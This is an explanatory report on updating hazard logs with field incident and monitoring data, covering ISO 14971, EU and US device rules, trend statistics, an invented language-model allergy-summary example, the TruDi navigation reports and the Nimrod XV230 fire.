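# Feeding Deployment Incidents and Monitoring Data Back into Hazard Analyses

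## How field information changes a hazard analysis

In a hazard analysis, engineers list the ways a system could cause harm, estimate how likely and how severe each would be, and choose measures to prevent them. They do this before anyone uses the system, so much of the analysis rests on assumptions. Once the system is in use, accidents, close calls, complaints and counts from monitoring software provide evidence. Medicine, aviation, defence and nuclear power have procedures for updating the analysis with this evidence, and some AI researchers want AI developers to adopt them.

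Initial estimates can be far off. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes lithium-ion aircraft batteries whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

### The terms

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines most of the terms needed for a medical device's hazard analysis in *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), known as ISO 14971. Harm is injury to people or their health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes someone or something to a hazard. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. In an invented example, a device summarises patient records for doctors who are about to prescribe a drug. A summary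 that leaves out an allergy is a hazard. The hazardous situation arises when a doctor relies on that summary to choose a drug, and the harm is the allergic reaction.

Leveson and Thomas define "hazard" more narrowly, as a system state that designers want to prevent and that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. An aircraft in flight is a potential source of harm, but it is not a hazard by this definition because nobody wants to prevent flight. The missing allergy is a hazard under both definitions.

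A control is a design feature, procedure or warning that should reduce a risk. A safety requirement is a testable statement of what the system or its operator must do to keep the risk acceptable. Engineers maintain a hazard log that records these along with each hazard and its causes, estimated risk and status. Medical device makers keep the equivalent in a risk management file. According to ASEMS's *Hazard Log* (2022), a procedure in the UK Ministry of Defence's online safety guidance, the log should cover accidents that could conceivably happen as well as those that already have. Information from the log also goes into the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

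An incident is an event in use that caused harm or breached a safety requirement. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. An event can be both. For example, if a pharmacist spots the missing allergy in time, nobody is harmed, but the summary has still breached a requirement. A precursor is an event that completes part of a known or possible accident sequence, such as a week in which the pharmacy's own allergy checker is not working. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, ranks events at power plants by how likely they made damage to the reactor core. Exposure is the amount of use, measured in units such as miles, flights or summaries. Analysts divide a count of events by exposure to get a rate.

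### Three ways to look for hazards

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts consider how each component could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), they map who or what controls each process in the system and look for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances even if nothing has broken.

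*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) traces the first two methods, which are the older ones, to military technology from the 1940s onwards and to the Apollo programme. Both look mainly for failures, but some accidents happen without any. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose leg sensors produced false signals as the legs unfolded. These signals were normal, but the software's requirements did not mention them, so the software treated them as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. Leveson and Thomas also report that STPA found everything the older methods found, and more, in every comparison they knew of. That claim deserves somewhat less weight because they developed STPA, but the point about accidents without failures does not depend on it.

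### From an event to a verified requirement

The procedure has eight steps: detect an event, record it, find its cause, compare it with the log, update the log, write or change a requirement, verify the change, and check in the field that it worked. Reliability engineers run a similar loop called FRACAS (failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system), which *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) applies to AI.

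Monitoring should catch problems even when they cause no harm. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers AI in robots and other machines, recommends logging near misses, repeated retries, human corrections and "unsafe successes" as well as accidents. In the example, a pharmacist prevents harm by noticing that a summary omits the patient's penicillin allergy and stopping the prescription.

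The hospital first makes the situation safe, then preserves the evidence. A useful record includes the time, the input, the output, how staff responded, what happened next, and the version and configuration of every part of the system. Version details are tedious to collect but very hard to reconstruct later.

To find the cause, the manufacturer compares all 200,000 summaries that the device has produced in three months with the underlying records. It finds six omissions, including the pharmacist's. All six come from records longer than 60 pages. The software that passes records to the model cuts the oldest pages when a record is too long, and in these six cases the allergy appeared only there. The model's summary was the visible error, but the model never received the allergy. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against blaming only the component that produced the final error,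 and this is the sort of case it has in mind. (Other faults take more work to attribute, such as replaying the same input through successive versions.)

The manufacturer had estimated in the log that 1 summary in 100,000 would omit an allergy. At that rate, 200,000 summaries should contain about two omissions, and if omissions occur independently, six or more would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. The six observed omissions give a rate of 3 per 100,000, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.1 to 6.5. The estimate was probably too low, but six events are too few to estimate precisely how far off it was.

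The omission rate also differs by record length. If one record in twenty runs past 60 pages, the six omissions all fall among 10,000 long records, a rate of 60 per 100,000, and the other 190,000 summaries contain none. The manufacturer had based its figure on three omissions in 300,000 test records, none longer than 60 pages, so the figure may have been right for the records it tested. The calculated rate depends, too, on how many summaries the manufacturer checked. If it had checked only half of them and found the same six omissions, the exposure would be 100,000 and the rate 6 per 100,000.

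ASEMS calls for updating the log whenever a relevant incident occurs, someone identifies a new hazard, or new information emerges about an existing one. (ISO 14971 likewise requires device makers to collect and review information from use.) One administrator makes the changes, and everyone else has read-only access. Each control has a named owner. The administrator closes hazards rather than deleting them and records why, so that later readers can see what people believed and when they stopped believing it. Leveson and Thomas add that if a hazard occurs after engineers thought they had prevented it, the engineering process or its assumptions contain a flaw that also needs repair. Here the manufacturer should ask why its test set contained no long records.

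A requirement often comes from reversing a hazard. For example, "a summary omits an allergy that the record contains" becomes "a summary must show every allergy that the record contains". Leveson and Thomas add a second kind of requirement for when prevention fails. In this example, the software must detect a missing allergy before a doctor sees the summary. They advise against specifying a particular solution in either requirement, since a better one may turn up.

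The developer then verifies the changed system against the requirement, this time with long records, and looks for problems the new control causes. A check that withholds too many summaries will delay prescribing, and staff may find a way to switch it off. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a study of AI models that predict how their surroundings will respond to actions, suggests a shadow or canary release as an intermediate stage. In a shadow release, the new version runs alongside the old one, but nobody acts on its output. In a canary release, a small share of users gets the new version first. If the results worsen, the developer can return to the earlier version or narrow the permitted use.

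The last step, checking the fix in the field, takes longer than people tend to expect. Even if the fix did nothing, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no omissions in the next 100,000 summaries. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer needs about 300,000 summaries without an omission, which would take four and a half months at the current pace. Better detection can also raise the count while the true rate falls, so the log should note any change in monitoring next to the counts.

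The assumptions in a hazard analysis need to be checked against field information, as do its rates. Leveson and Thomas recommend writing down how and when someone will check each important assumption, and what they will do if it proves false. Their example is the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany. The safety arrangements assumed that two air traffic controllers would be on duty, but this had not been true at night for some time before the crash.

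### The log entry before and after

Most of the fields below follow *Risk register*, a layout from NZTA, New Zealand's rail regulator. The status field follows ASEMS's shorter guide, also titled *Hazard Log*, which advises keeping a hazard open until someone has confirmed that the controls are in place.

| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, status | H-07, closed (acceptable risk) | H-07, open until the field check ends |
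| Hazard | Summary omits an allergy that the record contains | Same |
| Causes | Model leaves out an item | Model leaves out an item; software cuts the oldest pages of records over 60 pages |
| Possible harm | Allergic reaction, possibly fatal | Same |
| Rate of omissions | 1 per 100,000 summaries (3 in 300,000 tests) | 3 per 100,000 before the fix (6 in 200,000 in use); 60 per 100,000 for long records; rate after the fix not yet known |
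| Rate of harm | 1 in 5 million summaries, if 1 omission in 50 leads to a reaction | About 1 in 1.7 million before the fix, on the same assumption |
| Controls | On-screen reminder to check the record | Reminder; ordinary code, not the model, copies the allergy list; automatic comparison with the record |
| Requirements | R-12: a summary must show every allergy in the record (tests up to 60 pages) | R-12: same wording, with tests up to the longest record in use. R-31: the software must withhold any summary that lacks an allergy |
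| Assurance | Complaints from hospitals | Weekly count of withheld summaries and reported omissions, by version |
| Journal | Approval at release | Pharmacist's report, audit of 200,000 summaries, cause, decision, approver |

The assumption that one omission in 50 leads to a reaction stays in the analysis only because the new data barely test it. None of the six patients had a reaction, but if the assumption is right, six omissions would cause no reaction almost nine times in ten.

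### Four kinds of update

A review can leave the hazard analysis unchanged, revise a risk estimate, change a control or requirement, or identify a new hazard. The same six reports could have led to any of these outcomes, depending on what the investigation found.

| Kind of update | What the investigation finds | What the entry looks like afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Doctors added four of the six allergies after the device wrote its summaries, which leaves two real omissions in 200,000 | Estimate, controls and requirements stay; the journal gains the count, the exposure and the reason |
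| Re-estimated risk | All six are real, with no common cause, and the existing controls worked as intended | The rate rises from 1 to 3 per 100,000, and someone decides again whether the risk is acceptable |
| Changed control or requirement | The software cuts long records | The "after" column above |
| New hazard | Two of the six summaries stated that the patient had no known allergies | H-07 remains, with a link to a new entry, H-23: "Summary falsely states that the patient has no allergies" |

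H-23 should have its own entry because a blank space may send a doctor back to the record, while a false assurance gives the doctor no reason to look. The reminder on the screen will therefore do less good, and more than one omission in 50 may end in a reaction. In practice the kinds of change combine, and a changed control nearly always requires a new estimate. "No change" is the easiest outcome to abuse, so the reviewer should have to give a written reason for it. Otherwise the next reviewer will be unable to tell a considered decision from a report that nobody read.

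### What is different about language models

A deployed language-model system has several parts, often in the hands of different companies, and any of them could lose the allergy.

| Part | What it is | How it could cause an omission |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, learned in training, that determine what the model writes | Retraining for brevity makes the model drop items from long lists |
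| Version | The label of a particular release | The label now points to a new release, and the old tests no longer apply |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives with every request | Someone adds a 200-word limit |
| Harness | The software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory | It cuts the oldest pages, as in the example |
| Serving infrastructure | The computers and software that run the model and return its output | A fault garbles a small share of summaries |
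| Deployer | The organisation that uses the system, often one built on another company's model | The hospital adds scanned letters, which nobody tested |

A failure in an AI system may match no entry in the hazard log. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that traditional safety cases rely on known failure modes and a stable design. Developers learn what a language model can do only after training it, and some behaviour appears only in use or in tests that resemble use. Rismani and colleagues add that issues which look minor to each team can together cause harm, so a log organised by component has no entry for them.

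The failure may also be hard to recognize. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that the most consequential AI failures are plausible, spread across several components, and part of the normal routine before anyone calls them hazards. The paper is a perspective piece and does not estimate how common such failures are. But the allergy device fits the description well. A fluent summary with one line missing looks just like a good one, and doctors stop checking after months of good summaries.

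AI developers have only some of the tools they need to deal with this. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes a hazard log for AI systems, but its entries come from exercises before deployment, such as red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds that frontier developers are well placed to keep hazard logs because they already publish so much about tests and risks, but that they lack the established standards from which other industries derive safety requirements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on whether they had a way to add newly discovered risks to their risk models. Ten scored between 0 and 10%, and Meta scored highest with 75%. The scores are based on documents, so practice inside a company may be better. In health care, NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management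 standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* concedes that the current standards for health software do not adequately address the new risks of AI, and its focus groups wanted stronger monitoring after systems go live.

Many AI failures cannot be reproduced on demand. A language model usually chooses each word, or piece of a word, by a weighted random draw, so the same record can give a complete summary on one run and an incomplete one on the next. If a record produces an omission in one run out of 200, an investigator who replays it 20 times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The replay may also differ from the original in ways nobody logged, such as the contents of the system's memory. Failing to reproduce an omission is therefore weak evidence against it, and a poor reason to close the entry as "not considered credible", one of the labels ASEMS allows.

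Sometimes the part at fault has changed and nobody told the people who keep the log. AcqNotes' *Element 8 "Manage Life-Cycle Risk"* reproduces the relevant requirement from the US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E. For equipment in service, the standard requires procedures that keep risk staff aware of changes to hardware, software, users and missions, for instance by including those staff in the process that approves changes. A hospital has no such role in approving changes at the company that supplies its model. Lee and colleagues note that suppliers may update their models without notice and outside the system owner's control, which undermines a safety case that assumes a frozen configuration. A deployer can still look for the effects of a change by running the same few hundred records through the system every night and comparing the summaries. This would detect a large shift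 in behaviour, but not a rise in omissions from 1 to 3 per 100,000.

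## Medical devices under ISO 14971

Medical device manufacturers must by law keep their hazard analyses up to date, and clause 10 of ISO 14971 gives them a procedure for this. Van Vroonhoven, convener of the working group behind the standard, explains the clause in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*. The 2019 edition keeps the earlier principles but describes the required actions in more detail. The companion report ISO/TR 24971 (ISO, 2020) gives guidance on each clause, though manufacturers may satisfy the standard in other ways.

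### The four steps of clause 10

First, before it releases the device, the manufacturer must set up a system for collecting and reviewing information. Its risk management plan must include the activities involved. For the allergy device, the plan might specify who reads the weekly count of withheld summaries and at what count that person must open an investigation.

In the second step, the manufacturer must actively collect the information rather than wait for complaints. Van Vroonhoven lists as sources users, suppliers, new standards, alternative therapies and public information about similar products, including products outside medicine. The Johner Institute, which advises device makers, adds the bug lists of any outside software built into the device. The language model in the allergy device is outside software, so the manufacturer should follow the release notes and fault reports from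 the model's supplier, if the supplier publishes any.

In the third step, the manufacturer uses the four questions in the table below to review whether the information is relevant to safety. If any answer is yes, then in the fourth step the manufacturer goes back to the risk management file and decides whether to assess a new risk, reassess an old one or add controls. It also considers whether to act on devices that customers already have. Clause 10 does not prescribe a remedy for each question, so the responses in the table are only plausible ones for the allergy device.

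| Review question | What might prompt it | Work on the file | Devices already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a hazard or hazardous situation that the file lacks? | A summary states that an allergic patient has no allergies | Assess the new risk and choose controls | Warn hospitals; switch off the allergy section until a control is ready |
| Is an estimated risk no longer acceptable? | Omissions occur at three times the estimated rate | Re-estimate the risk and consider further controls | Update the software; until then, limit use to records of 60 pages or fewer |
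| Do the benefits no longer outweigh the overall residual risk? | Doctors reread the whole record anyway, so the device saves little time | Repeat the evaluation of all remaining risks against the benefits | Narrow the intended use or withdraw the device |
| Has the generally acknowledged state of the art changed? | Rival devices copy allergy lists with ordinary code and almost never lose an item | Check whether the old risk is still acceptable now that a safer method exists | Offer an upgrade |

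The last question can lead a manufacturer to reopen a risk management file even though nothing has gone wrong. A risk that was acceptable in 2023 may no longer be acceptable if someone else has since found a cheap way to remove it.

Van Vroonhoven describes an optional method that estimates the probability of harm by multiplying P1, the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, by P2, the probability that the situation then leads to harm. In the allergy example, P1 covers both the omission and the doctor's reliance on the incomplete summary. If doctors stop checking the full record, P1 rises even if the device omits no more allergies than before. A manufacturer that counts only omissions will miss this increase, so it would also need some measure of how often doctors open the full record.

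Under the standard, a manufacturer adding a control should first try to remove the hazard by design, then use a protective measure, and only then rely on information such as a warning. The allergy device originally relied on an on-screen reminder, the weakest kind of control. Clause 10 also requires the manufacturer to consider how the finding affects its earlier risk management activities. The Johner Institute gives examples of changes to the organisation itself, including more systematic testing and better selection of suppliers.

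### European law

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, makes this cycle a legal requirement. It sorts devices into classes from I (lowest risk) to III (highest).

| Article | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|
| 83 | Run a surveillance system for the device's whole lifetime and use the data to update the risk management file, among other things |
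| 84 | Write a surveillance plan |
| 85 | For class I devices, write a surveillance report and update it when necessary |
| 86 | For higher classes, write a periodic safety update report, at least every year for classes IIb and III and at least every two years for class IIa |
| 87 | Report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health, or 2 days for a serious public health threat; report corrective actions on devices in the field |
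| 88 | Report statistically significant increases in less serious incidents and expected side-effects |

The Regulation counts an incident as serious if it might have led to death or a serious deterioration in health. The pharmacist's near miss therefore probably qualifies, and the manufacturer would have to report it without waiting for a pattern. Article 88 covers lesser events. If the device sometimes left out a drug that causes only mild nausea, no single omission would need a report, but a rising number of them might.

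The draft *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025) from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the member states, explains this duty. An increase triggers a report only if it is large enough to affect the balance of benefit and risk, and the resulting risk is, or threatens to become, unacceptable. The manufacturer compares its count of events, which should be worldwide, with the frequency it stated in the device's technical documentation. Its surveillance plan must specify the statistical method and the observation period, which makes it harder to choose a flattering method afterwards.

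The draft also covers events that the risk file does not mention. The manufacturer analyses the new type of event, adds it to the file and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. From then on the event is "expected", which does not mean acceptable, and the manufacturer has to estimate its frequency and watch for trends. Under this rule, the new entry for false statements that a patient has no allergies would also need a baseline rate.

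A first trend report should contain a preliminary analysis, including any information on the cause, but later reports can correct it. In one of the draft's examples, a manufacturer initially blames a component and then finds that the cause is poor storage.

On 19 December 2025, MDCG published MDCG 2025-10, its final guidance on post-market surveillance as a whole (Al-Faruque, 2026, *MDCG outlines postmarket surveillance expectations under MDR/IVDR*). According to IPN's summary, *MDCG 2025-10*, surveillance data should continuously inform risk management, design, manufacturing, labelling and corrective action. The guidance leaves periodic safety reports to an older document.

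Some of these deadlines may soon change under the Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2025). Manufacturers of class IIb and III devices would update their safety reports after the first year and then every two years, according to A&O Shearman's *Medical devices*. The deadline for reporting serious incidents that involve no death, serious deterioration in health or public health threat would go from 15 to 30 days. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) adds that class IIa reports would need updating only when necessary. Parliament's health committee largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On 25 November 2026, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los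 reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. The Council must also agree, so the existing deadlines still apply.

For the allergy device, a two-year gap between reports means 1.6 million summaries. At 3 omissions per 100,000, that is about 48 omissions, compared with 24 in a year. This matters less if the manufacturer watches its data continuously, as Article 83 requires, and more if it treats the periodic report as the occasion to look. (The EU AI Act has its own incident-reporting duties.)

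### American law and planned changes

In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. These reports are normally due within 30 days. As Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?* explains, hospitals and importers have reporting duties too, but individual doctors and patients report voluntarily. The reports go into MAUDE, a public database run by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

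American rules have no direct counterpart to the EU's trend report, but the FDA's quality rules require manufacturers to analyse complaints and other quality data, and an inspector can ask to see the results. A manufacturer that corrects or removes a defective device may have to conduct a recall, which in US usage includes software fixes as well as physical returns. Recalls range from class I, where serious harm or death is reasonably likely, to class III, where harm is unlikely.

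Changing an authorised device can require a new application to the FDA, which is awkward for manufacturers that want to retrain AI software every few months. So since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what risks the changes could introduce. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR* reports that the European reform would let manufacturers agree similar plans with notified bodies, the private organisations that certify devices in the EU.

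For the allergy device, a plan could cover retraining the model on new records, provided the new version loses no allergies in a fixed set of tests. But if none of the tests included a record longer than 60 pages, new versions with the same fault would keep passing. The manufacturer should therefore use field data to update the tests in the plan as well as the entry in the log, though changing the plan may also need the FDA's approval. A plan does not help if the supplier of the language model replaces the model without notice, because nobody will have run the planned tests.

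### Testing six omissions for a trend

The allergy device's manufacturer expected two omissions in 200,000 summaries and found six. If omissions occur independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. With an expected count of λ, the probability of exactly k omissions is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!. To get the probability of six or more when λ is 2, one adds up the probabilities of zero to five and subtracts the total from 1:

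1 − e^(−2) × (1 + 2 + 2 + 1.333 + 0.667 + 0.267) ≈ 0.017

If the manufacturer had decided in advance to investigate any result with a probability below 0.05, six omissions would trigger an investigation, but five, with a probability of 0.053, would not.

That small gap matters because the manufacturer audited this quarter's summaries after the pharmacist had reported one of the six cases, so the quarter was not chosen at random. A cautious analyst would exclude that case because it prompted the audit, which leaves five.

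The estimate of 1 in 100,000 is also uncertain, since it came from only three omissions in 300,000 tests. To allow for this, an analyst can pool the nine omissions from tests and use. If the rate were the same in both, each omission would have a 40% chance of coming from use, where 200,000 of the 500,000 summaries were produced. The chance that at least six of the nine came from use would then be about 10%. So the manufacturer can be fairly confident that the device does worse than the stated figure, which is the comparison Article 88 calls for, but should be less confident that it does worse than it did in testing.

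All of this assumes that the manufacturer found every omission. Its audit may have found them all, but most device makers depend on reports from users. In the table below, the manufacturer expects two reports because it wrongly assumes that hospitals report every omission.

| True omissions | Share reported | Reports received | Probability of at least this many if two are expected | Likely conclusion |
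|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | All | 6 | 0.017 | The rate has tripled (correct) |
| 6 | One third | 2 | 0.59 | Nothing has changed (wrong) |
| 12 | Half | 6 | 0.017 | The rate has tripled (in fact it is six times the estimate) |

A manufacturer that knew hospitals reported only half of all omissions would expect one report instead of two. The probability of six or more reports would then be about 0.0006 instead of 0.017, which is much stronger evidence. The share of omissions that hospitals report can also change. If a safety notice or a news story leads staff to report 30% of omissions instead of 10%, the number of reports triples even though the device hasn't changed.

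Checking the data repeatedly also makes false alarms more likely. If the manufacturer's estimate is exactly right, an alarm set at six omissions a quarter goes off in 1.7% of quarters. Over three years of quarterly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18%. With 20 hazards in the log, each with two events expected per quarter, the chance is 28% in a single quarter. To keep the three-year figure for one hazard below 5%, the manufacturer would have to raise the alarm to eight, and the six omissions would not set it off.

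A higher threshold also misses more real increases, however. If the true rate has tripled, an alarm set at six has a 55% chance of going off in any one quarter, and an alarm set at eight has only a 26% chance. The chance of missing an increase also weakens one of the tests in MDCG's draft, which gives a count below the threshold as an example of evidence that a corrective action has worked. Even if a fix achieved nothing and the rate stayed at three times the estimate, 45% of quarters would have fewer than six omissions.

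The link with long records is the best evidence here, stronger than the trend test. Only one record in twenty runs past 60 pages, so if length made no difference, the chance that all six omissions would fall in such records would be 1 in 64 million. The analyst noticed the pattern only after seeing the data and might have noticed a thousand others, but multiplying the chance by a thousand to allow for that still gives only 1 in 64,000. Sorting the events by version, hospital and type of input takes little work, and a manufacturer should do it before arguing about whether 0.017 or 0.10 is the right probability.

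### The TruDi navigation system

TruDi shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021, its maker, Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, added machine-learning software to the system. The software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon picks. In February 2026, Reuters published an investigation of the device and of medical AI generally, which Tuoi Tre News republished as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026).

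In the roughly three years TruDi was on the market before the change, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one patient injury. Between the change and November 2025, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, which described injuries to at least ten people. Most of the injury reports alleged that the system had misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. One patient leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two had strokes after damage to a major artery.

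Both stroke patients have sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One of them also claims that Acclarent accepted a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system or its AI and the injuries. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims.

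Reports rose from eight in about three years, or fewer than three a year, to 100 in about four years, or 25 a year. A Poisson test would easily reject chance as the explanation for this ninefold rise, but it would not identify which of the many changes after 2021 was responsible.

| Possible explanation | What would help to test it |
|---|---|
| The AI software misled surgeons | Logs showing whether its functions were on, and what they displayed, during each operation |
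| Another software change or an accessory was at fault | Rates of error for each software version and each instrument |
| Surgeons used TruDi more often | The number of operations per year |
| Users reported a larger share of problems | The timing of reports compared with lawsuits, safety notices and news coverage |
| The injuries were ordinary complications of sinus surgery | Injury rates in similar operations without TruDi |

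Reuters does not say how many operations were performed, so readers cannot convert its counts into rates. The FDA also warns that the reports it receives often lack detail, that several sometimes describe the same incident, and that they are not enough on their own to establish blame.

Good evidence supports at least one explanation other than AI. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) records a fault in which version 2.3.1 of the software displayed the tip of particular curettes, which are scraping instruments, in the wrong place. The possible consequences included a leak of cerebrospinal fluid and damage to the base of the skull, both among the injuries Reuters found in the reports. The FDA gives the cause as "Software Design Change", and the record does not mention AI. Acclarent told customers to stop using the affected curettes with the system until they had installed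 version 2.3.2. The recall covered 141 systems. It shows that an ordinary software error tied to one version and one accessory can cause a navigation system to mislead a surgeon. It does not rule out a fault in the AI, since a device can have more than one fault, and it does not explain the strokes.

Under clause 10, the manufacturer does not have to prove that the device harmed patients before it acts, as the patients would in a lawsuit. A serious possibility is enough. A ninefold rise in reports, several of them about brain injuries, is sufficient reason to ask whether the estimated risk is still acceptable. The manufacturer can also obtain the logs far more easily than anyone outside the company.

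### Adverse-event and recall records

Reuters also counted at least 1,401 reports that the FDA received between 2021 and October 2025 about products on its list of 1,357 AI-enabled devices. At least 115 of them, or 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The other reports could concern a cable or a battery, so the total is a poor measure of problems with AI. The count of 115 may be too low, because a doctor who sees a wrong result often cannot tell which part of the device produced it.

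Investigating such reports can greatly change the count. At least 16 claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to data display problems and had told the FDA that "user confusion" caused some. Medtronic has an interest in that conclusion, and it declined to explain every incident fully. A confusing display is also a hazard, and belongs in the file with its own control.

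Recalls are somewhat better evidence, because a company has to acknowledge a problem before correcting it. In a study published in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls in the FDA's records. They found that 43% of the recalls came less than a year after authorisation. According to Reuters, this was about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. One possible reason is inadequate testing, since most AI devices do not have to be tested on patients before they go on sale. Another is that software faults may be quicker to find and correct than mechanical ones.

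Hardian Health, a consultancy, looked only at stand-alone AI software, such as programs that search scans for cancer. It combined the FDA's list of AI devices with the agency's adverse-event and recall records. Ten categories, covering 244 authorised devices, had no adverse-event reports or recalls. Three others accounted for 379 of the 388 reports, many of which came from a few conscientious companies. The maker of RayStation, a program for planning radiotherapy, had reported small issues more than 90 times.

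Hardian considers three possible explanations for the zeros: nobody uses the devices, they never fail, or nobody reports the failures. It favours the last because radiologists readily say they have seen AI make mistakes. This inference is convincing, although Hardian did not measure use or survey radiologists.

The reporting rules may account for part of the gap. Suppose a program is specified to find 95% of cancers. When it misses one of the other 5%, it is arguably performing as specified, so the manufacturer could decide that no malfunction has occurred. The EU's separate regulation for diagnostic tests addresses this by requiring manufacturers to state an expected rate of erroneous results and report significant increases. That approach seems better for AI software, where individual errors are normal but a change in their frequency needs attention.

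Whatever the reason for the zeros, they are a poor basis for estimating risk. The main difference between RayStation and the 244 products with no reports may be that RayStation's maker looks for problems, yet these figures make RayStation look more dangerous. Clause 10 encourages manufacturers to collect rivals' public reports, but a manufacturer should check whether those rivals report anything before using the reports to estimate its own risks.

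### What inspectors find

A manufacturer may collect good information and never add it to the risk management file. Thomas Peter, an FDA investigator, described the usual failings at a 2023 conference covered in RAPS's *MedCon*. Some companies write the file during development and do not update it once production starts. In other cases, the quality data contain recurring complaints about a risk that the file does not address, or a problem happens more often than estimated in the file. Some companies have no procedure for updating the file or do not follow the one they have. Peter gave no figures for how common each failing is. The Johner Institute lists this phase among the most common sources of deviations in audits and says that auditors often look first at the date of the file's last change.

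Peter also criticised companies whose threshold for corrective action depends only on how often a problem occurs. The Poisson test has the same weakness, because it counts every omission equally. If one of the six had been an omitted penicillin allergy that led to a death, the manufacturer should have acted on that case alone, however probable a total of six was. A sensible plan sets a low threshold for events that could kill and a higher one for nuisances, and bases both on the severity ratings in the file.

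Customers sometimes use devices in ways the manufacturer did not anticipate, and Peter wants the file to include those uses and their risks too. Hospitals can find some of them before anyone gets hurt. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) examines a program that marks suspicious tissue on biopsy slides, as part of a project in three groups of UK hospitals. The FDA had approved the program's cancer-detection module for checking a diagnosis a pathologist had already made. In the UK and the rest of Europe, the module is also approved for use during the first reading, which is how the UK hospitals used it. A mistake by the program could matter more in a first reading because the pathologist may see its answer before forming an opinion.

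Jia and colleagues mapped each step from the biopsy to the diagnosis, looked for hazards, and built a safety case that hospital staff could keep checking while the program was in use. They reason that no manufacturer can predict how every hospital will connect a program to its other systems and routines. They add that such an analysis may reveal a need for new controls and so influence later development. This requires the hospital to send its findings to the manufacturer and the manufacturer to add them to the risk management file.

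## The Nimrod XV230 fire and defence failure reporting

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force (RAF) aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Nimrods had leaked fuel for decades, and a hot-air duct on another Nimrod, XV227, had burst in 2004. The hazard log already had an entry for the danger that destroyed XV230, but the people who dealt with the leaks and the burst duct never connected them with that entry.

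### Failure reports and hazard tracking

Defence programmes use failure reports to make equipment more reliable and a hazard log to keep it safe. In the United States, a military handbook covers the first task with FRACAS, the failure-reporting loop. Its purpose, according to EverySpec's *MIL-HDBK-2155, Military Handbook* (1995), is to help managers improve reliability through prompt and disciplined use of failure and maintenance data. SAI Global's *MIL-HDBK-2155 Base Document* (1995) lists the main steps. For a leaking fuel coupling they might go like this:

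1. A mechanic reports the leak on a standard form, and someone confirms that the coupling really did fail.
2. Engineers analyse the coupling, in a laboratory if need be, and find that its seal has hardened with age.
3. They choose a correction, such as a new seal material or a fixed replacement interval.
4. They verify that couplings with the correction no longer leak.
5. They close the report, under the eye of a Failure Review Board.

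The fields in PPI's *Failure Analysis and Corrective Action Report* include the assembly, part number, serial number, hours of operation, symptoms and a failure type from a keyword list. An analyst can easily use these to find every failure of one part. Finding every failure that could contribute to one particular fire is much harder, because that requires a field for the hazard, or at least for the part's location in the aircraft.

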